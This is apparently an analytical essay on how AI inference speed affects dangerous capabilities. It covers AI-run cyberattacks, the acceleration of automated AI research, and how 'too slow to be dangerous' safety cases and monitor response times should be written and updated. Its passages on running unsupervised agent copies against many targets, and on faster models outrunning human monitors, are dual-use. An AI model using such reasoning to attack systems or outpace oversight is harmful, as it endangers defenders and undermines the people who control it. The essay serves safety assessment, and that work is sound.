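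An attacker can avoid much of this by not checking the agent's work. Liang's easiest category is routine work that a computer can verify, which an agent can do by itself. Liang thinks carrying out known cyberattacks is mostly routine, and Chismon's point about clear signals of success suggests that it is often easy to verify. An attacker who doesn't care which target is breached can also tolerate mistakes, and can run extra copies of the agent instead of supervising it. If each unsupervised attempt succeeds 36.6% of the time, ten independent attempts on different targets have a 99% chance of at least one success.

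Attacking one particular target is harder, because each failed attempt may alert the defenders. But the 36.6% figure is probably too low for real agents, since it assumes that any mistake ends the attempt. In one of the Unit 42 campaigns, an agent tried five different methods in turn after earlier ones failed.

So far attackers seem to have automated most steps, but not all. In the Unit 42 campaigns, people chose the objective, gained initial access and made the strategic decisions, while agents did the rest. Irregular argues that speeding up the steps that used to need scarce experts still shortens each round of trial and error, even with a person in charge. Other cases involved less human direction. TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, an opinion piece from August 2026, describes an intrusion into an AI infrastructure platform that an agent carried out from start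 to finish. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

Liang's model doesn't cover an AI that pursues its own goals, because nobody has to tell such an AI what they want. The AI still needs time to reason, though, and Liang treats new insights as a sequence that extra copies of the AI can't shorten. Liang concludes that a misaligned AI couldn't quickly develop novel capabilities, so there would be warning signs.

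That reassurance depends on the share of decisions that are novel and on serial speed, and both are changing. The share of novel decisions falls as models improve. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the AI Security Institute said two models had solved its hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. Liang notes that a system thinking 100 times faster than a human researcher could compress a year of sequential insight into a few days. The warning signs would still come in the same order, but defenders would have less than four days to act on them instead of a year.

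## Would faster AI researchers speed up AI research?

Researchers who think faster would speed up AI research, but by less than the gain in thinking speed, because they also have to wait for experiments to run. For scenarios in which AI researchers work 30 to 50 times faster than people and greatly outnumber them, guesses at the speedup in overall progress range from 1.5 times to about 20 times.

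AI companies treat automated AI research as a dangerous capability even though it harms nobody directly. Better models would do better research, which would produce still better models, and progress could become too fast for the people who check it. A safety case written for one model is less useful if its successor arrives in six months instead of two years. The pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict automation could compress many years of progress into months. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of new dangers from accelerating progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

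Researchers have also developed the argument over bottlenecks and speed further for AI research than for biology or hacking. Nearly all AI research happens on computers and consists mostly of thinking and computing, without the delays biologists face when they wait for mice to age.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Greenblatt and Lifland compare imaginary companies that differ in their staff and in how long the staff have to work. Each company has the same total computing power, 10 million H100-years (one H100-year is one H100 chip running for a year).

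| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | nobody above the median | like a future leading AI company | all world-class |

NormalCorp is the ordinary case. AutomatedCorp represents a company that runs 200,000 copies of an AI for one calendar year, each as good as the best human researcher and 50 times as fast.

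Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar change in staff, so he thinks AutomatedCorp should make progress at least roughly 10 times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why this step would matter less than the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. The estimates cover only algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of turning computing power into capable models, and not progress from buying more chips.

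Only part of the factor of 50 comes from each copy thinking faster than a person. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three, and better coordination and handing easy tasks to weaker models account for some of the rest, which leaves at most 17 for thinking speed. If people think at about 8.4 tokens per second, as Steinhardt assumed, 17 times that is about 140 tokens per second, roughly what Anthropic's fast mode delivers. That speed is enough only if the model reaches the same result in as few tokens as a person.

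Greenblatt has also proposed a formula for software progress, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute (the chips available for research) fixed, AutomatedCorp's 50-fold speed makes progress 50^0.55, or 8.6, times faster. The comparison implies a parallelization exponent of 0.3, so its 50-fold headcount is equivalent to only about 3.2 times the labour and makes progress 1.9 times faster. By this estimate, the two together make progress 16 times faster, with most of the gain coming from speed. That is near Greenblatt's guess of 20, even without counting the better staff.

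### Where the comparison might fail

Greenblatt and Lifland concede several reasons why going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp might speed up research less than going from NormalCorp to SlowCorp slows it down. Large staffs get in each other's way, so Greenblatt and Lifland cut SlowCorp's headcount only fivefold while multiplying AutomatedCorp's by fifty. SlowCorp's researchers also have only a week, and they would lose days of it to starting up and switching between tasks. Giving them two weeks would help, but Greenblatt and Lifland still expect a cut from a year to a week to hurt more than a cut from 50 years to one. And SlowCorp loses its best researchers, whereas AutomatedCorp only brings everyone up to the level of NormalCorp's best.

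A harder objection comes from economics. NormalCorp presumably divides its spending so that an extra dollar on staff brings as much as an extra dollar on chips, and such a company may lose a lot from a shortage of either but gain little from a surplus. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows far less wheat, but one with a hundred times as much hardly grows more. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computing power used in machine-learning research has varied more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so research doesn't seem to need staff and chips in a narrow range of proportions. They add that AI companies can't simply pay for faster or much better employees. But staff and chips both grew during those years, so that period doesn't show what happens when labour alone grows a hundredfold.

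Greenblatt doubts that anyone can know from how AI research works today, without experiments that vary the amount of labour, that faster staff would soon run out of useful things to do. He imagines aliens who have our chips but are 50 times slower than we are, with researchers no better than our median. They could make the same comparison, and their AutomatedCorp would look much like our NormalCorp. He argues that unless there is some reason to think returns to speed fall off at exactly human speed, we should guess about the same benefit from the step from our speed to AutomatedCorp's as from the step from the aliens' speed to ours.

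Taken literally, the comparison would let AutomatedCorp start a training run on 50,000 chips and wait five years for it to finish. The real company would have to do that run in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips, which works only if the run can be split efficiently across that many chips. Greenblatt and Lifland therefore tell readers to ignore any such advantage, and to ignore SlowCorp's trouble in dividing its runs. This keeps the comparison fair, but the comparison then can't show how much long experiments would slow a fast company down. For a researcher working 50 times as fast, waiting a day for an experiment is like waiting 50 days.

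### What AI researchers expected

People who run these experiments expected the waiting to matter. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine each of their colleagues replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a person, giving 900 times the original labour. In this scenario, computing power for research would keep growing at its usual rate, with enough extra to run the copies.

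Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that research was already short of compute, because there was a backlog of experiments to run. Their estimates, converted into speedups, look like this:

| Researcher | One past project | 3 to 5 years of progress | 10 years of progress | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2–2.5 | 3 (30 years) |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 | – | – |
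| 3 | 8–11 or more | – | – | 20 (60 years) |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5–3.3 | – |
| 5 | – | 3 | 5–10 | – |

Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20, which leaves out the lowest estimate. Greenblatt's formula, with the same penalty for headcount, gives about 11 for this scenario. Only one of the four estimates for the next three to five years is close to that.

The researchers disagreed most about how much extra thinking could make up for scarce chips. Copies could avoid badly designed experiments, stop failing runs early and test ideas on smaller models. Researcher 3 guessed that better allocation of people and chips could speed up a project 10 to 100 times, and Researcher 5 guessed 5%. Small experiments would gain the most, since writing their code takes longer than running it. But results from small models don't always carry over to larger ones. One researcher said that training on human feedback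 works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

Five people are a small sample, and the interviewers found them through their professional networks. The interviews date from March 2024, before AI agents did much research. The scenario changed both the speed and the number of copies, so the answers can't show which change the researchers thought would help.

### The dispute over AI 2027

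*AI 2027*, a forecast that Lifland and several others published in April 2025, assumes much larger speedups. The forecasters estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or more compute, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. By the median guess, people would need 3.4 years to get from an AI that matches the best coder at an AI company to one that matches the best researcher, 19 more to get to a far better researcher, and another 95 to reach superintelligence. The forecast assumes speedups of 5, 25 and 250 times at the start of these three steps, which cut the total from 117 years to less than two. It assumes a speedup of 2,000 times at superintelligence.

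In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the software developer Steve Newman objected that such figures require AI to accelerate nearly every part of the work. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the total, and AI doesn't really help with ten of them. Those ten take up at least 1% of the work, so research can't go more than 100 times faster.

Greenblatt answered in the comments that the forecast's superhuman researcher is, by definition, at least as good as people at whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck, as well as 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. Even if the ten activities can't be divided at all, each copy does them 30 times as fast, so the ceiling rises from 100 to 3,000. This reply depends entirely on serial speed, because with 900 copies at human speed the ceiling would still be 100.

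Newman responded that speed doesn't help where the AI lacks the skill, so a large team of fast AIs that choose experiments badly may achieve little. Greenblatt thought this was an objection to how soon the forecast expects such capable AIs, not to what they could do once they existed. In a follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman agreed that he had read the milestones too narrowly and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each one. He still found the speedups hard to believe, partly because the supply of chips, data and human experts would stay roughly fixed.

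The remaining objection was compute, which Greenblatt had said was the one that mattered. Experiments run on chips, so a faster researcher doesn't finish them sooner. Greenblatt thinks better judgement about which experiments to run could make the same chips more than 100 times as useful. He reasons that the best employee at an AI company gets perhaps ten times as much from a chip as the median one, and that an AI could exceed the best by two more factors of ten. This extrapolates well beyond anyone who has ever done the work, and he suspects that the forecast's speedups are too high.

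Another commenter pointed out that fast researchers could avoid slow methods. Engineers developed aircraft in a few decades without copying the slow evolutionary process that produced birds. If AIs learn enough from tiny models that train in minutes, the serial part of research shrinks even if no individual experiment runs faster.

### A ceiling on how many researchers can help

In place of the constant exponent in the usual growth models, Trammell puts a ceiling:

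effective research = the smaller of (researchers and equipment available, the amount that current methods can use at once)

He calls the methods that set the second quantity "parallelization technology". His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents so that one project can use more compute at a time. He thinks the number of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, but automation could increase that number so quickly that the ceiling becomes the tighter limit. The outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling rises.

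| How fast parallelization technology improves | What follows from automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | Progress keeps accelerating, as in the usual models |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research inputs | Progress still accelerates without end, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

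Nobody yet knows which row describes AI research. Trammell gives two reasons for a ceiling. Researchers have to coordinate, because a million of them are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. Experiments also have serial depth, meaning that part of the computation must wait for earlier computation. In a training run, for example, each adjustment to a model's weights starts from the weights that the previous adjustment produced.

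Only faster chips or similar advances can speed up that chain. A company can't avoid it by trying every possible setting at once, because a model with 10 trillion weights, each either 0 or 1, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings.

Faster inference lets a company get more from its AI researchers even after it has reached this ceiling, because each copy does more in a day and has no new copies to coordinate with. Experiments that depend on earlier results must still run one after another.

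### Thinking speed and training speed

Making a researcher think faster doesn't by itself make experiments run faster. Suppose each round of research takes 8 hours of thinking and coding, then 16 hours of running the experiment, and depends on the result of the previous round.

| Change | Length of a round | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 hours | 1 |
| Thinking 50 times faster | 16.2 hours | 1.5 |
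| Experiment twice as fast | 16 hours | 1.5 |
| Both | 8.2 hours | 2.9 |
| Thinking 50 times faster, and an experiment a quarter as long | 4.2 hours | 5.8 |

Doubling the speed of the experiment helps about as much as making the researcher 50 times faster. The last row shows the kind of gain Greenblatt has in mind, where the researcher uses the extra thinking to find a smaller experiment that answers the same question.

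Faster inference also speeds up some kinds of experiment. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights towards the better ones. Writing the answers is inference, so doing it faster shortens that part of the run. Faster inference also shortens tests of finished models. It doesn't speed up ordinary training on existing text, because the model doesn't write anything.

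AI researchers and experiments also compete for chips. Greenblatt assumes that AutomatedCorp uses 20% of its compute to run its researchers. It could switch to something like Anthropic's fast mode, with tokens 2.5 times as fast and twice as much compute per token, and run fewer copies to keep the total number of tokens the same. The researchers would then use 40% of the compute, leaving 60% for experiments instead of 80%. By Greenblatt's formula, with a headcount exponent of 0.3, the faster copies would raise progress by 42% and having less compute for experiments would cut it by 12%, for a net gain of 25%. The formula ignores how long each experiment takes, so the gain would be smaller for a company that mostly waits for long runs.

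### What happened in 2026

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speedup.

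Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the view that waiting for experiments would stop AI from speeding up research at all. How much it counts against a limit at some larger speedup is less clear, because a doubling is at the low end of what Forethought's researchers expected from full automation, and Anthropic still employs people to do research.

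Outsiders also can't check the reasoning on bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the redacted parts include the analysis of various bottlenecks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

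The acceleration also surprised people who expect large effects from automation. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about ten times as much research labour. Capabilities grow with training compute as well as software, so software progress would have to be about two to three times faster. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, and that speedup requires four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, which raises her estimate to about ten. She compares this to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes in the rest of the world, and thinks that no amount of hiring could have done the same.

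She describes a serial speedup, but she derives the factor of ten from the doubling and a formula, not from a measurement of how fast anyone works. Ten extra days per day could come from an agent that finishes an afternoon's coding in minutes, from twenty agents that work while the researcher sleeps, or from a model that makes fewer mistakes.

Tadepalli disputes the share of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. He argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and that counting those extra chips brings AI's share below half. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle the dispute, because Tadepalli is talking about the compute used for research. If he is right, the speedup came partly from extra chips that eased the bottleneck Forethought's researchers had identified, and faster thinking without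 them would have achieved less.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finish individual research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing inference and serving code.

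Faster tokens would do little for an agent watching a training run, because it mostly waits. It saves time by noticing faults overnight, which it could do at any token speed. Writing inference code involves much more sequential thinking, but an agent that fails three times out of four would mainly fail sooner if it were faster. Speed helps if a test can tell good attempts from bad ones, because the agent can then try again. Inference code also determines how fast the models run, so for now agents are weak at work that could speed them up.

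*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development, and that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. That sum indicates how much AI labour one person can use, but not whether it comes from one fast copy or hundreds of ordinary ones.

### An experiment that would separate speed from numbers

Neither company's evidence isolates the effect of serial speed. Over the months it covers, the models became more capable, fast service tiers appeared, staff ran more agents, and the companies bought more chips.

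A controlled test could change one of these at a time. Trammell suggested a contest between agent groups of different sizes, all working on one problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The contest could also vary speed. Researchers could run one model on the fastest service available and hold back its tokens for some groups, so that every group used the same weights and hardware. One copy at 750 tokens per second could compete against 14 copies at 54, which write about as many tokens in total. All groups would get the same chips for experiments and the same deadline, and the researchers would repeat each condition several times, because one lucky idea could decide a single contest.

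They should also vary how long the experiments take. Suppose an agent at standard speed needs 30 minutes of thinking per round. The table shows how many rounds, each building on the last, fit into 48 hours.

| Length of each experiment | One standard copy | One copy 14 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 72 | 237 |
| 1 hour | 32 | 46 |

Fourteen standard copies could run many more experiments than one if they had the chips, but none of them could build a chain of more than 72 dependent steps with ten-minute experiments, or 32 with one-hour ones. If the fast copy won clearly with ten-minute experiments and barely at all with one-hour ones, the time experiments take to run would be the bottleneck, as Forethought's researchers expected. If it kept its lead in the longer contest by finding smaller experiments that gave the same answer, that would support Greenblatt's view. If the 14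 copies did as well as the fast one in both contests, chains of dependent steps would matter less for this kind of research than either side supposes.

A problem this small can't represent training runs that last weeks. OpenAI could run a rougher test on its own staff, who already use Ultrafast, by giving the fast tier to randomly chosen projects and comparing their progress over a month with that of the other projects.

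## How should a claim that a model is too slow to be dangerous be written and kept up to date?

Anyone who claims that a model is too slow for a dangerous project should give the speed at which the claim would become false. That break-even speed follows from three estimates: how much sequential thinking the project needs, how long it waits for other things, and how soon it has to finish. A new service tier can take a model past that speed in a day. Inability arguments hold that a system lacks the capability to cause a harm, and the best-known template for them leaves out the model's speed.

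### Where time enters the 2024 template

The cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues sets limits on time and money in an appendix that defines the attackers.

| Attacker | Money per operation | Time per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, technical non-expert or cybersecurity apprentice | up to $1,000 | several weeks |
| Cybersecurity practitioner | up to $1,000 | none given |
| Moderately resourced state | $1–10 million | several months |
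| Well-resourced state | $10 million to $1 billion | years |

The appendix also defines a realistic test setting, which includes a compute budget. Such a budget limits how many tokens the model can write, but not how fast one copy writes them. In the main text, speed comes up mainly in connection with new kinds of attack. Goemans and colleagues note that these could cause harm faster than anyone monitoring the system can respond, and they leave the remedy to whoever writes a full safety case.

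The template doesn't specify how fast the model runs. Its test exercises are puzzles scored only on whether the model finds a hidden string, so the time taken doesn't affect the score. Speed would matter if the testers set a time limit. In ten hours, a copy running at 50 tokens per second can write 1.8 million tokens, and a copy running at 750 can write 27 million. Testers can avoid this problem by limiting tokens instead of hours.

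Attackers' time limits give a bottleneck claim little support. Suppose the made-up job from earlier sections, which has 20 hours of external waiting, 100 hours of sequential thinking and 880 hours of divisible thinking, were an attack. At baseline speed, 1,400 copies would finish it in about 121 hours, well within several weeks. The deadline in a bottleneck claim therefore has to come from how fast defenders react.

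The budget limit offers more protection. The job takes about 176 million tokens, which would cost about $7,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's standard output price, seven times the weaker attackers' budget. That protection lasts until a sufficiently capable model sells for less than about $5.70 per million tokens.

### What company documents cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The tests are meant to approximate the most an attacker could get out of a model, so OpenAI uses the "highest-capability tier of system settings", a version that almost never refuses, and the best available agent software. A tier that runs the same model faster gives the same answers, so a tester could reasonably think it adds no capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes running capability tests at maximum reasoning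 effort to get an upper bound on what the model can do, but maximum effort also makes the model slower.

The framework has one wall-clock threshold. A model reaches the Critical level for AI self-improvement if it causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Faster inference would count towards this threshold automatically, but OpenAI calls the threshold a lagging indicator, since the progress has to happen before anyone can measure it.

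OpenAI also reviews a model again after a significant change in how it deploys the model, if the change makes the earlier report inapplicable. Its examples are allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. They don't include a faster service tier, but an internal safety group decides unclear cases. Two standard ways to make a model faster are distilling, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, and quantizing, which stores the weights at lower precision. A footnote exempts most distilled or quantized versions of OpenAI models below the High threshold, unless OpenAI has reason to expect a significant gain in capability.

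OpenAI announced Ultrafast 48 days after its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention tests of dangerous capabilities at the new speed, though OpenAI may have run some. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5 System Card* covers a model that the company also sold in a setting that uses extra parallel computing power. OpenAI didn't repeat its safety evaluations in that setting because it considered the existing results strong proxies. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports tests of a single agent unless it states otherwise, although xAI can also deploy the model as a team of agents.

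Outside reviewers don't necessarily ask about speed either. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, looks for the test setup, comparison baselines and numerical metrics. Its examples include agent software and extended thinking, but not tokens per second.

### The break-even speed

With many copies, the time for divisible thinking nearly vanishes, and the job takes X + S/v hours, where X is external waiting, S is sequential thinking and v is the speed of each copy relative to the baseline. It meets a deadline D if X + S/v ≤ D, which rearranges to

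v ≥ S / (D − X)

as long as D is longer than X. For X = 20, S = 100 and a deadline of 48 hours, the break-even speed is 100/28, or about 3.6 times the baseline. If the baseline is 50 tokens per second, that is 179 tokens per second.

An attacker with fewer copies needs each copy to run faster, because S becomes S + P/N, where P is the divisible thinking and N is the number of copies. A hundred copies would each have to run at 194 tokens per second, and ten copies at 336.

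The result depends heavily on the deadline.

| Deadline | Break-even speed (baseline = 1) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 25 | 1,250 |
| 36 hours | 6.3 | 313 |
| 48 hours | 3.6 | 179 |
| 72 hours | 1.9 | 96 |
| 120 hours | 1 | 50 |

If defenders can shut an attack down in 24 hours instead of 48, the attacker's model must run seven times as fast. The required speed also changes if the estimate of external waits is wrong. With a 48-hour deadline, the break-even speed is 132 tokens per second if the waits total 10 hours and 278 if they total 30.

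### How long the claim lasts

If the speed that attackers can get doubles every d months, the claim expires after

d × log₂(break-even speed / speed available now)

months. The table uses the 48-hour deadline.

| Speed available now | Shelf life, doubling every 12 months | Shelf life, doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens per second | 22 months | 11 months |
| 125 tokens per second | 6 months | 3 months |
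| 150 tokens per second | 3 months | 6 weeks |

A claim that starts from standard speed when attackers can already buy a faster tier overstates its own shelf life several times over.

In practice, though, top speeds have grown in jumps. On 12 August 2026, the fastest service for a top model ran at about 150 tokens per second. The job takes 53 hours at that speed, so the claim would have held with five hours to spare, and someone who assumed that speeds double every year would have expected it to hold for another three months. The next day, OpenAI announced Ultrafast, which runs at up to 750 tokens per second and cuts the job to 27 hours. The claim would then have been false for customers with access.

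### What the claim should state

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, write that a safety case holds "in a given operational context". For a claim about pace, that context includes how fast one copy runs and who has access to that speed. The table shows what a complete claim would contain, using made-up entries for the same job.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | Members of the public who use the provider's service |
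| Baseline speed | 50 tokens per second |
| Fastest speed this actor can get | 125 tokens per second, in fast mode |
| Sequential thinking | 18 million tokens |
| External waits, with evidence | 20 hours, from logs of trial runs |
| Deadline, with evidence | 48 hours, from response times in drills |
| Margin | Break-even speed is 179 tokens per second, 1.4 times the fastest available |
| Events that trigger a review | Any service above 150 tokens per second, shorter waits, or a model that needs fewer tokens |

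The claim should give the length of the sequential thinking in tokens, because a figure in hours depends on both the number of tokens and how fast the model generates them. A new model that reaches the same result in half the tokens saves as much time as one that generates tokens twice as fast.

A margin of 1.4 is thin. If the waits turned out to be 10 hours, the break-even speed would be only slightly above fast mode. The AI Security Institute advises trusting an inability argument less as test scores approach the danger level, and the same advice applies to speeds.

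Each line in the table adds a chance of error. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through a fragment of the cyber template with seven components. They needed about 99.3% confidence in each component to be 95% confident in the whole fragment. A claim about pace that rests on five independent estimates, each 95% certain, would have only a 77% chance of holding. Barrett and colleagues expect high confidence to be hardest to reach for judgements about the future.

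A developer can also make a weaker claim that is easier to support. For example, it could claim only that the public can't finish a particular project within 48 hours as long as nobody outside the company can run one copy faster than 125 tokens per second. This doesn't require forecasting future speeds, but somebody has to keep checking whether the condition still holds.

### Revising the claim as speeds change

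Engineers have traditionally written safety cases before a system enters service and expected them not to change. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the traditional view: an argument that needs updating after the system enters operation was invalid to begin with. Aviation researchers have proposed an alternative, the dynamic safety case, which engineers revise throughout a system's life. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) sets out the approach, and *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) links measurements of safety performance to the relevant parts of the safety case.

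*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes a method for automated vehicles that could also guide revisions of this claim. Developers choose indicators and set a threshold for each. When an indicator crosses its threshold, they look for the cause. Often they only need to correct an assumption, but sometimes they have to change the structure of the argument.

The main indicator for a claim about pace would be the fastest inference the actor can get. If a new service reached 160 tokens per second, the developer would update that entry, recalculate the margin and probably keep the claim. At 200 tokens per second, the claim would be false, and the developer would have to remove it and rely on something else, such as safeguards.

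Hawkins and Ryan, of the University of York, propose using the safety case itself to decide what to monitor, instead of relying on whatever data happen to be available. For the table above, this would mean tracking how long defenders take to respond and how long the external waits last, as well as how fast copies run. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends reissuing the case after each design change, but a rule that only covers changes to the model would miss a new service tier such as Ultrafast, which runs the same model as standard service.

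One change can also affect other parts of the case, which *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls a ripple effect. For instance, OpenAI's framework allows a developer to argue that monitors will catch malicious users "within an acceptable time frame". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when OpenAI's agents use the model internally, a monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. If a person takes five minutes to react, a copy of the model writes about 16,000 tokens at 54 tokens per second, or 225,000 at 750 tokens per second. A faster tier can therefore weaken both the claim that a model is too slow and the safeguards a developer would rely on instead.

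Companies can revise a conclusion quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded the night before, after tests over the previous few days, that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the upcoming Astra model. A provider can also finish its review before launching its own speed tiers, but it has no advance notice of tiers that other companies launch. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) found that there are still few applications of dynamic safety cases.

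### Models that anyone can download

A developer that has published a model's weights can't control how fast other people run it. Goemans and colleagues point out that because people can copy and redistribute such a system, nobody can effectively take it offline, so its safety case needs more foresight.

The relevant speed is then the highest anyone could reach on hardware they can buy or rent. Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3 can reach up to 215 tokens per second on ordinary H100 chips with speculative decoding. At that speed, an attacker with a model of that design and enough skill would finish the example job in about 43 hours, without special chips or any permission beyond a rental contract. Specialised services are faster still and can appear within days of a model's release. The few companies that run them could refuse suspicious customers, but the developer can't make them.

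The claim also has to hold for as long as the model remains useful to attackers. If the fastest available speed grows 3.7-fold per year, as it did for top models between mid-2023 and August 2026, a claim meant to last two years needs a break-even speed about 14 times the fastest speed available at release. Few projects made up mostly of thinking would have a break-even speed that high.

### Limiting access to the fastest tiers

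A provider that hosts its own model can keep a claim about pace true by controlling who gets its fastest service. Access to OpenAI's Ultrafast mode is already limited, but for commercial reasons. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* says OpenAI chooses customers by workload fit and availability, and Cerebras' *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* invites applicants to describe their use case. Sina Finance's *Cerebras首席执行官：公司难以满足OpenAI Ultrafast容量要求* (2026), a Chinese newsflash, reports that demand far exceeded capacity in November, which led to usage-based limits. These limits will loosen as capacity grows, so a safety case shouldn't count on them.

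OpenAI already restricts some help with security work for safety reasons. Its *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme in which vetted defenders meet fewer refusals, and OpenAI could vet customers for its fast tier in the same way. It could also cap each customer's use of that tier. In the example job, an attacker who switched between 750 and 50 tokens per second would need to write about 14 million of the 18 million sequential tokens at the higher speed to finish within 48 hours. A cap below that would stop a single account from finishing in time, but an attacker could continue the same chain of reasoning from a second one. The cap would also affect ordinary customers, since 2,800 support conversations of 5,000 tokens each use 14 million tokens.

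Slowing down suspicious sessions would disrupt ordinary customers less than limiting their access. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity. It could instead return the session to standard speed during the review, so that a wrongly flagged customer could keep working. An attacker's 14-million-token job would take about five hours at 750 tokens per second. If the provider returned the attacker to standard speed after three hours, the job would take 78 hours and miss the deadline.

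Restricting speed mainly harms defenders, since small organisations are less likely than large ones to pass vetting. If the lack of fast tokens lengthened defenders' response time from 48 to 72 hours, the attacker's break-even speed would fall from 179 to 96 tokens per second. Fast mode already offers the public more than that, so the claim that the model is too slow to be dangerous would be false.

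Access limits also do nothing about a company's own agents or about resold accounts.

### Claims that don't depend on speed

If external waits alone take longer than the deadline, faster inference can't make the project finish in time. In the earlier biology example, everything except the model's reasoning took 95 weeks, and authorities needed six months to react. A claim about that project doesn't have to mention tokens per second or be reviewed when a new service tier is released. The developer should instead watch for anything that shortens the waits, such as a quicker laboratory method.

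Such a claim is fairly robust even when the waits exceed the deadline by only a little. Suppose the waits take 50 hours and the deadline is 48. If the attacker lets an agent make a decision that used to take a person five hours, the waits fall to 45 hours and the claim no longer holds at every speed. But the model would have to fit 100 hours of sequential thinking into the remaining three hours, which takes 33 times the baseline speed, or about 1,670 tokens per second.

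The claim also stands if the model fails a necessary step however long it thinks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of the model on real software and hardware without planted flaws. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. If a project depends on a step that difficult, running Astra 14 times faster would mostly make it fail sooner.

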